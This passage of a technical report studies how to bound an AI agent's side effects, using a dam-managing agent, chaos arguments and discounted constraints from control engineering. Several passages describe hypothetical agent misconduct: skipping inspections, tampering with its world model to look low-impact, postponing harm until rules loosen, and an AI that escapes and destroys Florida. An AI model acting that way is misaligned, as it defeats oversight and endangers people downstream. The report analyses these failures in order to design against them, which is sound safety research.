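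To keep the total risk over those 50 years to 1%, the city could divide it evenly among the 2,600 weeks. Each weekly check would then need about 780,000 simulations without a violation to give the same confidence. If there were no end date and the city made week t's share of the risk proportional to 1/t², the check in the last week of year 50 would need more than 3 billion simulations, and later checks would need even more.

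## How uncertainty about the present limits claims about the future

Any forecast of the agent's effects has to start from a description of the present, and no agent has a complete one. The waterworks agent can read the gauges on the dam but can't see inside the concrete. It can still assign probabilities to the dam's possible conditions and revise them as new readings come in.

Most research on side effects uses Markov decision processes, which are models where the agent always knows the current state. Naiff and Goel want researchers to restate the methods for *partially observable* processes, in which the agent has to infer the state from observations such as gauge readings. They also want to assume that the agent's model of the world is imperfect. The agent would have to use that model to predict both the baseline and the effects of its own actions.

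### A crack that nobody can see

Suppose the agent gives a hidden crack in the dam a probability of 2%, and the baseline chance of failure is again 1% a year either way. The agent's plan leaves that at 1% for a sound dam but raises it to 50% for a cracked one. Averaged over the agent's beliefs, the probability of failure is

$$0.98 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 50\% = 1.98\%.$$

The averaged ratio is therefore 1.98, just within the bound κ = 2. But the actual dam is either sound, with a ratio of 1, or cracked, with a ratio of 50. The bound holds for the actual dam with 98% probability, so the plan passes a rule that requires 97% certainty but fails one that requires 99%.

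The averaged rule limits the total risk as the agent estimates it, but it lets extra safety in one state offset danger in another. If the plan also halved the risk for a sound dam, the risk for a cracked one could rise to 75.5% without breaking the averaged bound, so the bound would not protect people who live below a cracked dam.

The state-by-state rule doesn't allow this trade, but it ignores how bad the exceptions are. If the plan made a cracked dam certain to fail, the bound would still hold with 98% probability, so the 97% rule would still accept the plan. The averaged rule would reject it, because the overall probability of failure would be 2.98%. For any event E, a state-by-state rule with required certainty c guarantees only that

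$$P(E \mid \text{agent}) \le \kappa \, P(E \mid \text{baseline}) + (1-c),$$

since E could be certain in every state where the bound fails. With κ = 2 and c = 99%, this caps the dam's probability of failure at 3%. For a catastrophe with a baseline probability of 0.01%, the cap is 1.02%, which is about a hundred times the baseline. A designer who worries about rare catastrophes needs the averaged rule as well, or a required certainty much closer to 100%.

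The rules also affect whether the agent has a reason to check for a crack. Suppose a sonar survey finds 90% of cracks and never gives a false alarm. A clean result would lower the probability of a crack to 0.2%, which satisfies the 99% rule, so an agent under that rule has a reason to order the survey. Under the 97% rule or the averaged rule, the agent is already allowed to go ahead. The survey can't help it finish the task and has a 1.8% chance of stopping it, so an agent whose only goal is to finish the task has a reason to skip the survey.

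Naiff and Goel warn about a more extreme version, in which the agent alters its own world model until the model predicts that the agent's impact is low. They think an agent would have more incentive to do this than to tamper with a reward signal, because it would also help the agent achieve its goals in the real world. They found little research on the problem.

### The butterfly objection

A survey can find a crack, but many other differences are too small to measure, and some of them grow. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different futures. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, an error of one part in a million grows a millionfold in about 20 days, making the forecast useless. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

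The weather behaves roughly like this, and it affects who is born. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can change the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds, so that a genetically different person is born. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong gives the example that if the plant in his back garden had been a different species, the atoms in the Sun would be in different positions within eight minutes. If any difference from the baseline counts as impact, then every action has an enormous impact in the long run, and a limit on impact can't separate lifting a finger from flooding a valley.

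Yudkowsky raises this objection in the 2012 discussion of Armstrong's post. In his example, someone asks an AI whether a certain program halts, and the AI answers yes. Reading the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realizes this, escapes, and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can, so that the world matches the baseline again.

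### Why a sneeze barely changes the odds

Christiano replies that the AI wouldn't expect the sneeze to make any difference. The sneeze may be one of the causes of a particular hurricane, but so are countless other events that the AI can't predict. He suggests a model in which a hurricane occurs if an odd number of a million possible events happen, so changing any one of them always changes the outcome. But if even one of the other events is a fair coin flip, the probability of a hurricane is 50% with or without the sneeze.

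The result is almost the same if the AI knows a great deal. Suppose the other events are independent, and event i happens with probability pᵢ. Then the sneeze changes the probability of a hurricane by

$$\prod_i \left|1 - 2p_i\right| .$$

If the AI is 99% sure about each of a thousand other events, every factor is 0.98 and the product is about two in a billion. Real hurricanes don't depend on odd and even numbers, but Christiano says his argument works for any outcome that is sensitive enough to many inputs.

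The commenter wedrifid objects that this background probability exists only in the AI's ignorance, since the sneeze does decide whether Florida survives in the universe of the example. wedrifid adds that the sneeze becomes informative once the AI knows anything about every other event. Christiano answers that the amount of information falls exponentially with the number of events that the AI doesn't know almost perfectly. Christiano's argument is stronger if a rule limits only foreseeable changes, as the ratio bound does. But it doesn't cover effects that the AI can foresee, such as the new source of energy that results from an answer in wedrifid's other example.

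The same reasoning applies to births. A lifted finger might eventually change the identity of every child born in a city, but not the expected number of births or how many of the children are likely to become nurses. The futures with and without the lifted finger are like two large random samples from the same population. *Massive consequences*, a forum post, describes the effect of a choice as a small expected benefit plus a random effect with a very high variance. If the benefit is 1 and the random effect is typically about 1,000 in either direction, the choice has about a 50.04% chance of turning out well, but its expected benefit is still 1.

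### How finely to describe the present

This reply works for averaged probabilities, but the butterfly objection returns if the state-by-state rule uses too detailed a description of the present. Suppose physics is deterministic and the world state w includes the position of every air molecule. Given w, a hurricane in a particular year is either certain or impossible, with or without the agent. If hurricanes hit the city in 10% of years and the two futures have diverged so far that their hurricanes are independent, they disagree in 2 × 10% × 90%, or 18%, of world states. In those states the ratio of the two probabilities is either zero or infinite. The bound then holds with a probability of at most 82%, even if the agent has only lifted a finger, so a rule that requires 95% certainty forbids every action.

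Armstrong describes a similar problem in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. If the AI estimates the difference between the two futures directly, without first estimating each probability, it may suspect that its being switched on will cause a hurricane somewhere. It would then expect a large difference even though it has no idea where the hurricane will be.

So w should include the crack in the dam but not the air molecules. One reasonable boundary is to include whatever someone could find out before the agent acts. This boundary moves as the agent gets better at measuring and predicting. Naiff and Goel raise a similar worry that as an agent learns more about the world, its idea of low impact may stop matching what people mean by it.

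In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna considers a person who might walk in and spoil something, and says that the agent's effects should be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with an average over possible outcomes. In a simulation, the designer can do this by reusing the random seed, a number that determines all the simulated chance events. Krakovna finds this unsatisfying because it is unclear how it would carry over to the real world. Chaos makes the comparison harder still, since the agent's own movements could eventually affect whether the person comes in. Such a comparison seems feasible for the next minute but not for the next decade.

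### Variables that forget and variables that don't

Christiano also makes the stronger claim that if enough randomness enters a chaotic system, it often settles into the same distribution of outcomes even after quite a large change. This requires the influence of the system's starting point to fade over time.

A reservoir could behave this way. Suppose the chance of a low reservoir is 40% after a low year and 10% after a normal one. In the long run, the reservoir is low in one year out of seven. If the agent drains it once, the chance that it is low is 40% the next year, 22% the year after that and 16.6% the third year. These chances are 2.8, 1.5 and 1.2 times the long-run rate, and soon nobody could tell from the reservoir's level that the agent had drained it.

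A growing economy has no fixed level to return to, and an extinct species doesn't come back. The table compares the ratios for four invented cases, assuming that random variation in economic growth is about three percentage points a year and independent from year to year, and that the fish species is in no further danger after the first year.

| What the agent does | Listed event | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 100 | Year 1,000 |
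| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drains the reservoir once | Reservoir is low | 2.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Makes the economy 10% larger, once | Economy is above its baseline median | 2.00 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Adds 0.1 percentage points to growth every year | Economy is above its baseline median | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.71 |
| Raises a fish species' risk of extinction in year 1 from 1% to 10% | Species is extinct | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

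The reservoir's ratio is back below 2 by the second year and stays there if the agent leaves the reservoir alone, so a designer can cover the whole future by checking the first few years. The economy's ratio also falls after a one-off boost, but much more slowly, because random growth takes a long time to hide the boost. The ratio falls because it becomes harder to say where the economy would have been without the boost, even though the economy never returns to that path.

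The agent's effect on the fish species doesn't fade, so a check at any later date would find it. The change in the growth rate is harder to detect because its effect is almost invisible at first. With κ = 2, it breaks the bound only after about 410 years, when the economy's chance of being *below* its baseline median drops from 50% to less than 25%. Listing each year's growth separately doesn't help, because a change of 0.1 points is tiny compared with the random variation, so the ratio is only about 1.03 every year.

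New technology can belong to either group. If someone else would have invented the same device ten years later anyway, the ratio for "this device exists" returns to 1 once both worlds have it. But the ten-year head start might permanently change which country or company is in charge.

A designer could therefore give each variable its own horizon. For variables where the effects of a change fade, the horizon only has to cover the time during which the agent keeps acting on them, plus the time the effects take to fade. For a change in a growth rate, no finite horizon is safe.

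Armstrong's 50-year test in *Reduced impact AI* also depends on some information being lost. A little noise in the data could plausibly hide disturbed air, but it would not hide an extinction.

Christiano's proposal avoids slow variables by penalizing only changes that happen outside the AI's insulated box during the next hour. After 30 minutes, someone destroys everything in the box except the answer, which nobody reads until the hour is over. Yudkowsky asks whether the safety comes from the impact measure or just from the deadline, the limited length of the answer and the destruction of the computer. Christiano replies that the measure is only a formal way of telling the AI to stay in its box, and that he was defending it against the butterfly objection. Once someone reads the answer, the penalty no longer limits the answer's effects on the economy or the fish.

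### Steering chaos on purpose

An agent can keep acting, unlike a sneeze, which is a single stray input. One participant in the discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that people can control a chaotic system by intervening at many points. To reduce hurricane damage, they might disrupt the warm air as a storm forms, or steer the storm later. They could also change tax and insurance policy decades in advance so that fewer people build holiday homes on the coast, which requires no weather forecast.

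Repeated corrections can also stop small differences from growing. If an error of one part in a million doubles every day and the agent halves it every day, the error stays small indefinitely, and so does each correction. The agent would need extremely good measurements to do this with real weather. But if it could, it would know what its corrections would achieve, so the effect would appear in its probabilities. A ratio bound on the agent's whole plan would detect this effect, but a bound on each small correction separately might not.

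Krakovna thinks that a penalty that ignores butterfly effects gives the agent an incentive to use them to get what it wants, but that including them creates other strange incentives. She suggests requiring the agent to act in ways that people can understand. For example, an AI that tried to swing an election by serving apricots to a voter who wanted biscuits would have trouble explaining why it chose apricots. Krakovna doesn't know whether this requirement would work, and she says that nobody has a good definition of butterfly effects.

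The ratio bound doesn't need that definition, because it counts any effect the agent can predict, however small the cause. But the agent has to use its best model when it calculates the ratio. A designer might prefer a weaker model that, like people, can't predict chaotic effects. An agent that planned with a better model could then cause a hurricane on purpose, and it would look like chance under the weaker model.

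### Methods that tolerate uncertainty

Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that any method for limiting side effects has to work in chaotic environments that the agent can only partly observe. Many effects that people care about are delayed, such as those of nuclear waste or the debris from a destroyed satellite. Even an AI with a complete set of human values could cause a catastrophe if it didn't know what its actions would lead to.

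They conclude that none of three leading methods meets this requirement:

- Relative reachability averages over every state of the environment, so the agent has to know all of them. Its rollouts also accumulate uncertainty.
- Attainable utility preservation has the same trouble with rollouts. It might manage without full observation if the agent can still learn how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal.
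- The future-task method is the most exposed to accumulating uncertainty because it simulates the baseline from the moment the agent starts. The other two methods restart their simulations at each step.

With all three methods, the agent also has to learn about its environment before the method works properly. If it learns in a simulation, the real world may be different. If it learns in the real world, it can cause damage before its estimates are accurate.

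Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiments, and their claim that rollouts are "impossible to compute properly" is too strong for some variables. Past records give a good estimate of the chance of rain on a particular day next year, and a ratio bound needs only that chance, not a prediction of whether it will rain. For the reservoir, the agent could check such estimates against decades of measurements. It has no comparable record for the effects of a new technology over several centuries, so its probabilities of those effects depend almost entirely on its model.

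## Letting the required certainty fall with time

Some forecasts get worse the further ahead they extend, so an agent may be able to reach a given level of certainty about next year but not about the next century. A designer could require high certainty about near effects and less about distant ones.

In the discussion of *Reduced impact AI*, the participant who proposed a second slice of the future would like the measurement window to go on forever, but thinks uncertainty makes that "virtually impossible". The participant suggests that perhaps the required certainty "could decay with passing time" while the ratio stays close to 1 throughout. Armstrong replies that this could be interesting. Neither says how fast the certainty should fall, and later work on side effects doesn't seem to have taken up the suggestion. Control engineers have developed a similar idea for a different purpose.

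### A limit on discounted violations

Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, study a system that changes in steps:

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + \omega_k .$$

For a pair of water tanks, the state x could be how far each level is from its target, u the pump settings, and ω a random disturbance such as rain or a burst of demand. The matrices A and B describe how the levels carry over from one step to the next and how the pumps affect them. The controller measures the state exactly at every step. It has the average disturbance, which is zero, and a measure of how much disturbances vary, but doesn't need their full distribution. The disturbances may be unbounded.

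A violation is a step at which some chosen quantity, Cx, reaches its limit, here scaled to 1. The controller has to keep costs low while satisfying a discounted constraint:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, P\big(\lVert Cx_k\rVert \ge 1\big) \le e .$$

The sum is the expected number of violations, with later ones counted less. It would usually be infinite without the discount factor γ, because new disturbances mean the risk at each step never falls below some positive minimum. Discounting keeps the sum from exceeding 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

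### Why a large storm defeats an ordinary limit

The controller uses model predictive control, which means it plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, measures the result and plans again. This works only if there is always a plan that satisfies the constraint.

Suppose a rule requires the water level to stay within a metre of its target with 95% probability at each step, and a change to the pumps takes two steps to affect the level. If no storm can raise the level by more than 20 centimetres per step, the controller can leave enough room for the storms it can't counter in time. If storms have no maximum size, one will eventually raise the level by three metres. The level will then almost certainly still be out of range at the next step, whatever the controller does, so no plan satisfies the rule and the optimization has no solution.

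Some earlier controllers switch to a backup calculation when this happens. Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2020), in *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, object that the backup may ignore the latest measurement and so perform badly. Their own controller changes the limit instead:

1. It measures the state and works out how large the last disturbance was.
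2. It takes the rest of its previous plan, adjusts it for that disturbance, and calculates an upper bound on the plan's discounted violations. This bound becomes the new limit, εₖ.
3. It looks for the cheapest plan that stays within εₖ and carries out the first action.

The adjusted old plan always meets the new limit, so the controller always has at least one allowed plan. Engineers call such methods constraint tightening, although here the limit can also loosen. After a bad storm, it may be far above e.

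The original guarantee survives because the limit can't loosen too much on average. Yan and colleagues prove that

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_k[\varepsilon_{k+1}] \le \varepsilon_k - \lVert Cx_k\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the amount the current step uses up. If γ is 0.9 and the limit is 1, a step that uses 0.1 leaves an average next limit of at most 1, while a step that uses nothing lets the average rise to at most 1.11. Adding up these inequalities over all steps shows that the expected discounted total, calculated at the start, can't exceed the first limit, which the controller sets to e. Because this bound is an average over all the storms that might come, it guarantees much less to people who have just had a bad one.

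### Chebyshev's inequality

The controller can't calculate the violation probabilities exactly because it doesn't know the distribution of the disturbances. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the mean and the variance:

$$P\big(\lVert Cx\rVert \ge 1\big) \le \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Cx\rVert^2 .$$

If the level is on target on average with a standard deviation of half a metre, the chance that it is off by a metre or more is at most 25%. For a normal distribution the true chance is about 4.6%, so the controller is often much more cautious than necessary. The inequality also turns the constraint into a limit on squared deviations, so a level three metres off target counts nine times as much as a level one metre off, although the original constraint would count each as one violation.

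The controller was cautious in simulations. In the 2018 paper, Yan and colleagues set γ to 0.9 and the limit e to 3.5, and ran the controller 1,000 times for 100 steps each. The discounted sum of violations was about 0.83, less than a quarter of the limit. They attribute the gap to Chebyshev's inequality. For a controller that ignored the constraint, the same upper bound would be 4.70, so they say only that such a controller *may* break the limit.

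The 2020 simulations model two coupled tanks, with γ = 0.9 and e = 1.5. The new feature is a feedback gain (how strongly the controller reacts to deviations) that can change over time. Across 10,000 runs, Yan and colleagues compared a fixed, very cautious gain with two methods of relaxing it.

| Controller | Average running cost | Discounted sum of violations (limit 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed gain | 639.9 | 0.448 |
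| Gain relaxed by method 1 | 8.4 | 0.914 |
| Gain relaxed by method 2 | 96.2 | 0.769 |

Method 1 doubled the violations but cut the cost by almost 99% and stayed well within the limit. Besides Chebyshev's inequality, Yan and colleagues mention three possible reasons for the low violations: the tightening adds caution, good plans may cause few violations, and both methods are designed to lower the cost, not to reach the limit. In a separate test, an algorithm based on sampled scenarios came closer to the limit, with a sum of 1.30, but had a higher cost than method 1.

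The savings arise because the controller eventually stops responding to the constraint, which should worry a designer who wants lasting safety. With method 1, the gain reached the value that is best without the constraint by step 200 in all 10,000 runs. Each step stands for 0.05 seconds, so within ten seconds the controller was reacting as if there were no constraint. This is harmless for tanks that settle near their targets anyway, but an AI agent might have much more to gain from violations once they carry almost no weight.

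### The certainty implied at each step

None of the terms in the sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed e. The violation probability at step k is therefore at most e/γᵏ, and the implied certainty is at least

$$1 - \frac{e}{\gamma^k} .$$

With e = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the required certainty starts at 95% and falls faster and faster. If a violation is permanent, like the dam's failure, it also counts at every later step. Its total weight is then γᵏ/(1 − γ), which is 20 times as much, so the constraint is stricter.

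| Step | Certainty that there is no violation at that step | Certainty that no permanent violation begins at that step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95% | 99.75% |
| 20 | 86% | 99.3% |
| 40 | 61% | 98% |
| 58 | 2% | 95% |
| 59 | None | 95% |
| 116 | None | 4% |
| 117 | None | None |

From step 59, the constraint allows a violation that is certain to happen, as long as it lasts one step and is the only one. From step 117, it allows a violation that is certain and never ends. The dam therefore has some protection for more than a century if a step is a year, but for less than five days if a step is an hour.

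These certainties are minimums, and the agent can't drop to the minimum at every step. A 14% chance of a violation at step 20 uses up the whole limit, leaving nothing for any other step. If the designer enforced only the middle column, separately at each step, the agent could accumulate a discounted sum of about 3.9, which is 78 times the limit. If the agent spreads its risk evenly, the discounted constraint allows a violation probability of 0.25% per step forever.

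The experiments used much looser limits. With γ = 0.9 and e = 3.5, the constraint doesn't restrict the probability of a violation at any single step taken alone. It would still be met if the system were certain to violate its limit at each of the first four steps, or at every step from step 10 on. The results are good evidence that the method works as proved, but the experiments didn't test a strict safety standard.

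All of these steps are counted from when the agent starts. A designer could restart the count at every step, so that the agent always had to be 95% certain about its immediate effects. That brings back the problem with the storm, since the agent may have no plan that satisfies a limit of 0.05 after a large storm. Restarting the count also doesn't prevent harm that the agent has already set in motion and can't stop. A dam failure planned for step 117 would satisfy the limit on the first day. On the second day it would be only 116 steps away and would break the limit, but by then the damage might be impossible to prevent.

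Applying the constraint to side effects also changes what the probabilities describe. The tank controller knows the current state and is uncertain about future disturbances, while c(t) concerns the agent's beliefs about the present. The discounted sum works for either kind of probability, but the proof that the controller always has a plan applies only to the tanks.

### Other ways for certainty to fall

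A designer can also choose c(t) directly. The schedules below all start at 95%. The two exponential schedules and the hyperbolic one use a rate of 2% a year, and the discounted constraint uses γ = 0.98 and e = 0.05.

| Schedule | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard cut-off after year 50 | 95% | 95% | None | None |
| Implied by the discounted constraint | 94% | 86% | 62% | None |
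| Exponential, 0.95e^(−0.02t) | 78% | 35% | 13% | 0.004% |
| Exponential to a floor, 0.6 + 0.35e^(−0.02t) | 89% | 73% | 65% | 60% |
| Hyperbolic, 0.95/(1 + 0.02t) | 79% | 48% | 32% | 9% |

Once the required certainty falls below 50%, the agent may carry out a plan that it expects to break the ratio bound. The requirement still rules out plans that are nearly certain to break the bound, but this is weak protection.

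The hard cut-off makes sense if the agent's effects stop mattering after some date, such as the planned demolition of the dam. Otherwise it rewards an agent for delaying harm until year 51. The exponential schedule assumes that the reason for relaxing the requirement grows at a constant rate, for example because the agent's model has the same chance of becoming outdated every year. Adding a floor assumes that some of the agent's knowledge never goes out of date. If the only doubt about a plan is a 4% chance of a crack in the dam, and the plan is safe for a sound dam at every date, the agent can be 96% certain that the plan is safe in any given year. Lowering the requirement below 96% wouldn't help this plan and would allow worse ones.

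The hyperbolic schedule suits a designer who doesn't know how fast the agent's model will become outdated. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, explain the mathematics, which they take from work by Sozou in 1998. They discount a future reward by the chance that the agent survives to collect it. If the hazard is a known constant λ, that chance is e^(−λt), which is ordinary exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). If the hazard is unknown, the agent has to average over its possible values. For an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is

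$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt} .$$

Here, "survival" would mean that the agent's model is still good enough to predict the agent's side effects. Suppose the model's yearly hazard of becoming outdated is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%, which averages 2%. The model then has a 46% chance of lasting 100 years, nearly all of it from the low-hazard case, compared with 13.5% if the hazard were known to be 2%. A model that has lasted a century probably has a low hazard, so it is less likely to fail in the next year than it was in its first. In the formula, the hazard falls from k to k/(1 + kt) after t years, so a hazard of 2% falls to 1% after 50 years.

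Fedus and colleagues note that other distributions of possible hazards give other discount functions. The hyperbola can't replace γᵏ in the discounted constraint because the weights 1/(1 + kt) add up to infinity, so any constant risk, however small, would eventually exceed the limit.

Hyperbolic discounting has a reputation for inconsistency. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. After a year, they would want to switch to the $1 million. Exponential discounting avoids this reversal because the relative weight of two dates depends only on the time between them.

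That advantage doesn't carry over to required certainty if the designer restarts the schedule every year. Under the exponential schedule in the table, a plan needs 35% certainty about year 50 at the start but 95% when year 50 arrives, and the hyperbolic schedule has the same problem. The agent will usually have learned more by then, so some plans will pass the stricter test, but others will fail it after the agent has carried them out.

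### Caring less, knowing less and expecting to correct

A single discount factor can hide different reasons for giving the future less weight. People may care less about distant harm, the agent may know less about it, or someone may get a chance to prevent it.

Caring less about later harm is a value judgment. If a flood in 100 years matters a tenth as much as one today, a designer could accept ten times the probability, and the discounted constraint makes this kind of trade. This is a reason to accept more harm, not less certainty about whether the harm will happen, since the agent may know that the flood is coming. People who think that future lives count as much as present ones will reject it. Yan and colleagues use the discount to prioritize the near future and to ensure that the controller always has a plan, and they don't defend it as an ethical principle.

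The agent's poorer knowledge of the distant future is a direct reason to require less certainty about it. If the agent can't be more than 70% certain about the effects of any useful plan in 100 years, a requirement of 95% will leave it doing nothing. Lowering the requirement lets it act, though a cautious designer might prefer it to do nothing. A designer who lowered the requirement because the agent knew too little should raise it again if forecasts improve, but one who lowered it because they cared less about the distant future would have no reason to.

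Rethink Priorities, a research organization, estimated how fast forecasts lose their value by comparing statistical forecasts with the results of eight trials in development economics, such as cash grants and deworming. Over periods of 1 to 20 years, the noise in the forecasts grew gradually and roughly linearly. A Bayesian who starts by expecting no effect should then give a forecast a weight that also falls roughly like 1/(1 + kt), although no unknown hazard is involved. The summary of the work puts this weight at 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168, while the introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years. Both pairs of figures extrapolate far beyond 20 years of data, and Rethink Priorities warns that the extrapolation is very sensitive to the choice of model.

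These weights can't serve as values of c(t). A weight of 10% would shrink a predicted harm to a tenth of its size, because the calculation starts from an assumption of no effect. An agent that used these weights could become more confident that its distant side effects are small just because its forecasts are poor. The trials support the idea that forecasts become less reliable slowly, but they don't establish how much certainty a designer should require.

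Expecting a chance to correct damage means predicting what other people will do. If the city's engineers have a 5% chance each year of finding and repairing any damage to the dam, only 7.7% of such damage will remain after 50 years. But a good forecast of the dam's failure already includes those repairs, so a designer who also lowers the required certainty because of them counts them twice. Repairs also don't help with an extinct species, or with damage that the agent has hidden from the engineers.

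A schedule based only on dates treats all distant effects as equally hard to predict. Suppose the waterworks agent chooses a cheap pipe lining that it is 99% certain will start releasing lead in year 150. The discounted constraint in the table requires no certainty from year 149 onwards, so it would allow a year of poisoned water. It would also allow permanent poisoning that began in year 342 or later. The agent can predict the lining's effects very well, so there is no reason to relax the requirement for them. A designer could set a separate schedule for each listed event, with a slow decline for corroding pipes and a faster one for the city's economy.

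Those schedules should be fixed before the agent starts. If the required certainty fell whenever the agent knew little, the agent could make a risky plan acceptable by not inspecting the pipes.

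## Keeping the ratio bounded while certainty falls

The combined rule keeps κ fixed and lets the required certainty c(t) fall. For effects at time t, the ratio must lie between 1/κ and κ in world states that together have a probability of at least c(t). With κ = 2 and c(50) = 80%, the agent needs to be only 80% sure that the dam's ratio in year 50 will be within the bound, but the bound is as tight as in year 1.

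The ratio comes from Armstrong, and the falling certainty comes from the discussion of *Reduced impact AI*. The example schedule, the repair and the dam calculations below are original to this report, and nobody has tested them experimentally.

### How a delay makes a plan acceptable

Consider a schedule that starts at 99.9% and falls towards 90%, with t in years:

$$c(t) = 0.9 + 0.099\,e^{-0.05t}.$$

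The agent again gives a hidden crack in the dam a probability of 2%. It plans to pump hard for one year, which would give a cracked dam a 50% chance of failing that year but wouldn't affect a sound one. The bound κ = 2 therefore holds with 98% probability. The rule requires 99.4% certainty for pumping in year 1, so it forbids the plan then, but it requires only 97.7% for pumping in year 5, so it allows the plan by that point.

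Every falling schedule rewards delay for some plans. Here the reward is not justified, because the crack exists now and is no harder to find if the harm comes later. A designer could set separate requirements for different kinds of doubt. The agent would need 99% certainty about anything an inspection could settle now, whatever the date of the harm. The requirement would fall only for doubts that grow with the length of the forecast, such as doubt about how much water the city will use.

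The schedule is also far too loose for rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe has a baseline chance of one in a million a year, and the listed event is that it has happened by year t. The agent could make it certain in every world state where the bound fails, so the rule allows the following:

| Year | Required certainty | Baseline chance by then | Highest chance the rule allows | Multiple of the baseline |
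| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.4% | 0.0001% | 0.58% | 5,800 |
| 5 | 97.7% | 0.0005% | 2.3% | 4,600 |
| 10 | 96.0% | 0.001% | 4.0% | 4,000 |
| 60 | 90.5% | 0.006% | 9.5% | 1,600 |

The fall in certainty is only part of the problem, because the multiple is largest in year 1. Even 99.4% certainty permits thousands of times the baseline risk. As certainty falls, the permitted chance grows in absolute terms, becoming 16 times larger by year 60.

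### Tying certainty to the baseline probability

To avoid this, a designer can start from the total risk and work backwards to the schedule. Write p₀(t) for the baseline probability of a listed event E. As with a fixed required certainty, the worst case gives the cap

$$P(E \mid \text{agent}) \le \kappa\, p_0(t) + 1 - c(t).$$

Suppose the designer wants the overall probability to stay within κ′ times the baseline, where κ′ is somewhat larger than κ. The cap guarantees this if

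$$1 - c(t) \le (\kappa' - \kappa)\, p_0(t).$$

The permitted doubt can therefore grow only in proportion to the baseline probability of the event. With κ = 2 and κ′ = 3, the required certainty for the dam is 1 − p₀(t), or 0.99ᵗ. It falls from 99% in year 1 to about 90% in year 10, because by then the dam has nearly a 10% chance of having failed anyway. For the one-in-a-million catastrophe, it falls only from 99.9999% to 99.999% over the same period, and to 99.99% after a century.

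Few forecasts warrant that much confidence. An agent that assigned even a one-in-a-thousand chance to a serious mistake in its model might have to do nothing. The designer could instead limit the catastrophe's averaged probability directly, without a certainty schedule, but the agent would then have to estimate tiny probabilities accurately. A larger κ′ makes the requirement easier to meet but allows more risk. A smaller κ also leaves more room for exceptions, but it sets a stricter limit in all other world states.

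This repair limits the total risk but doesn't stop the agent from postponing harm. Under the repaired schedule, the rule allows hard pumping from year 3, two years earlier than before. If the agent waits until then, the dam's overall chance of failing by the end of that year is 3.9%, compared with 3.0% under the baseline. That is well within the bound κ′ = 3, but a cracked dam would still have a 50% chance of failing that year. To protect people below a cracked dam, a designer has to keep the certainty about cracks at 99% for every date.

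### When survival counts too

The cap on failure stops restricting the agent once κ′p₀(t) reaches 1. For the dam with κ′ = 3, this happens in about year 41, when the baseline chance of failure passes one third. From then on, the agent could make failure certain without tripling its baseline probability.

The designer can add a limit on how much the agent reduces the dam's chance of survival. Let s₀(t) be the baseline chance that the dam is still standing. The agent might destroy the dam in every world state where the bound fails, and those states could account for up to 1 − c(t) of s₀(t). In the others, the agent may divide the chance of survival by κ. To keep at least s₀(t)/κ′ overall, it is enough that

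$$1 - c(t) \le \left(1 - \frac{\kappa}{\kappa'}\right) s_0(t).$$

The right-hand side shrinks as survival becomes rarer, so the required certainty rises again. The table uses κ = 2 and κ′ = 3.

| Year | Certainty needed to limit failure | Certainty needed to protect survival | Certainty needed for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.0% | 67.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 69.9% | 90.4% |
| 29 | 74.7% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
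| 41 | None | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| 100 | None | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| 500 | None | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The rise protects against an agent that damages only the most durable dams. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a dam stands on solid rock and would last forever, and that otherwise it has a 1% chance of failing each year. Its baseline chance of standing in year 500 is then about 1.65%, most of which comes from the solid-rock case. A plan that destroys the dam only in that case satisfies the bound with 99% probability. If the plan also halves the dam's chance of survival in the other case, the overall chance falls to about a fifth of the baseline.

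If the baseline chance of survival is the same in every world state, as in the example with the crack, the worst case is milder. The certainty needed to protect survival is then κ/κ′, or 67%, at every date. So the designer needs to know whether the facts the agent is unsure about also affect how long the dam would last without the agent.

### Fixed and restarted clocks

An agent that replans every year needs a starting point for t. A fixed clock counts from the day the agent starts, while a restarted clock counts from each new decision. With a restarted clock, next year's effects always have to meet the strictest requirement. The table applies the original schedule to three ways of causing harm if the dam is cracked.

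| Plan | Fixed clock | Restarted clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pump hard now, with harm in the first year | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Wait four years, then pump hard, with harm in year 5 | Allowed | Forbidden when the time comes |
| Start something now that can't be stopped and causes harm in year 5 | Allowed | Allowed |

With a fixed clock, both kinds of postponed harm are possible, and the certainty requirement loosens as the agent gets older. After 60 years, the agent needs to be only 90.5% certain about what it will do to the dam next week. Restarting the clock prevents the agent from simply waiting for a looser requirement, but it still allows slow harm that nobody can stop by the time the requirement tightens.

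One way to close this gap is to date a harm from the moment it becomes unavoidable. The third plan would then need 99.4% certainty today. A plan the agent could still stop later would only have to meet the lower requirement for distant effects, because there would be time to learn more.

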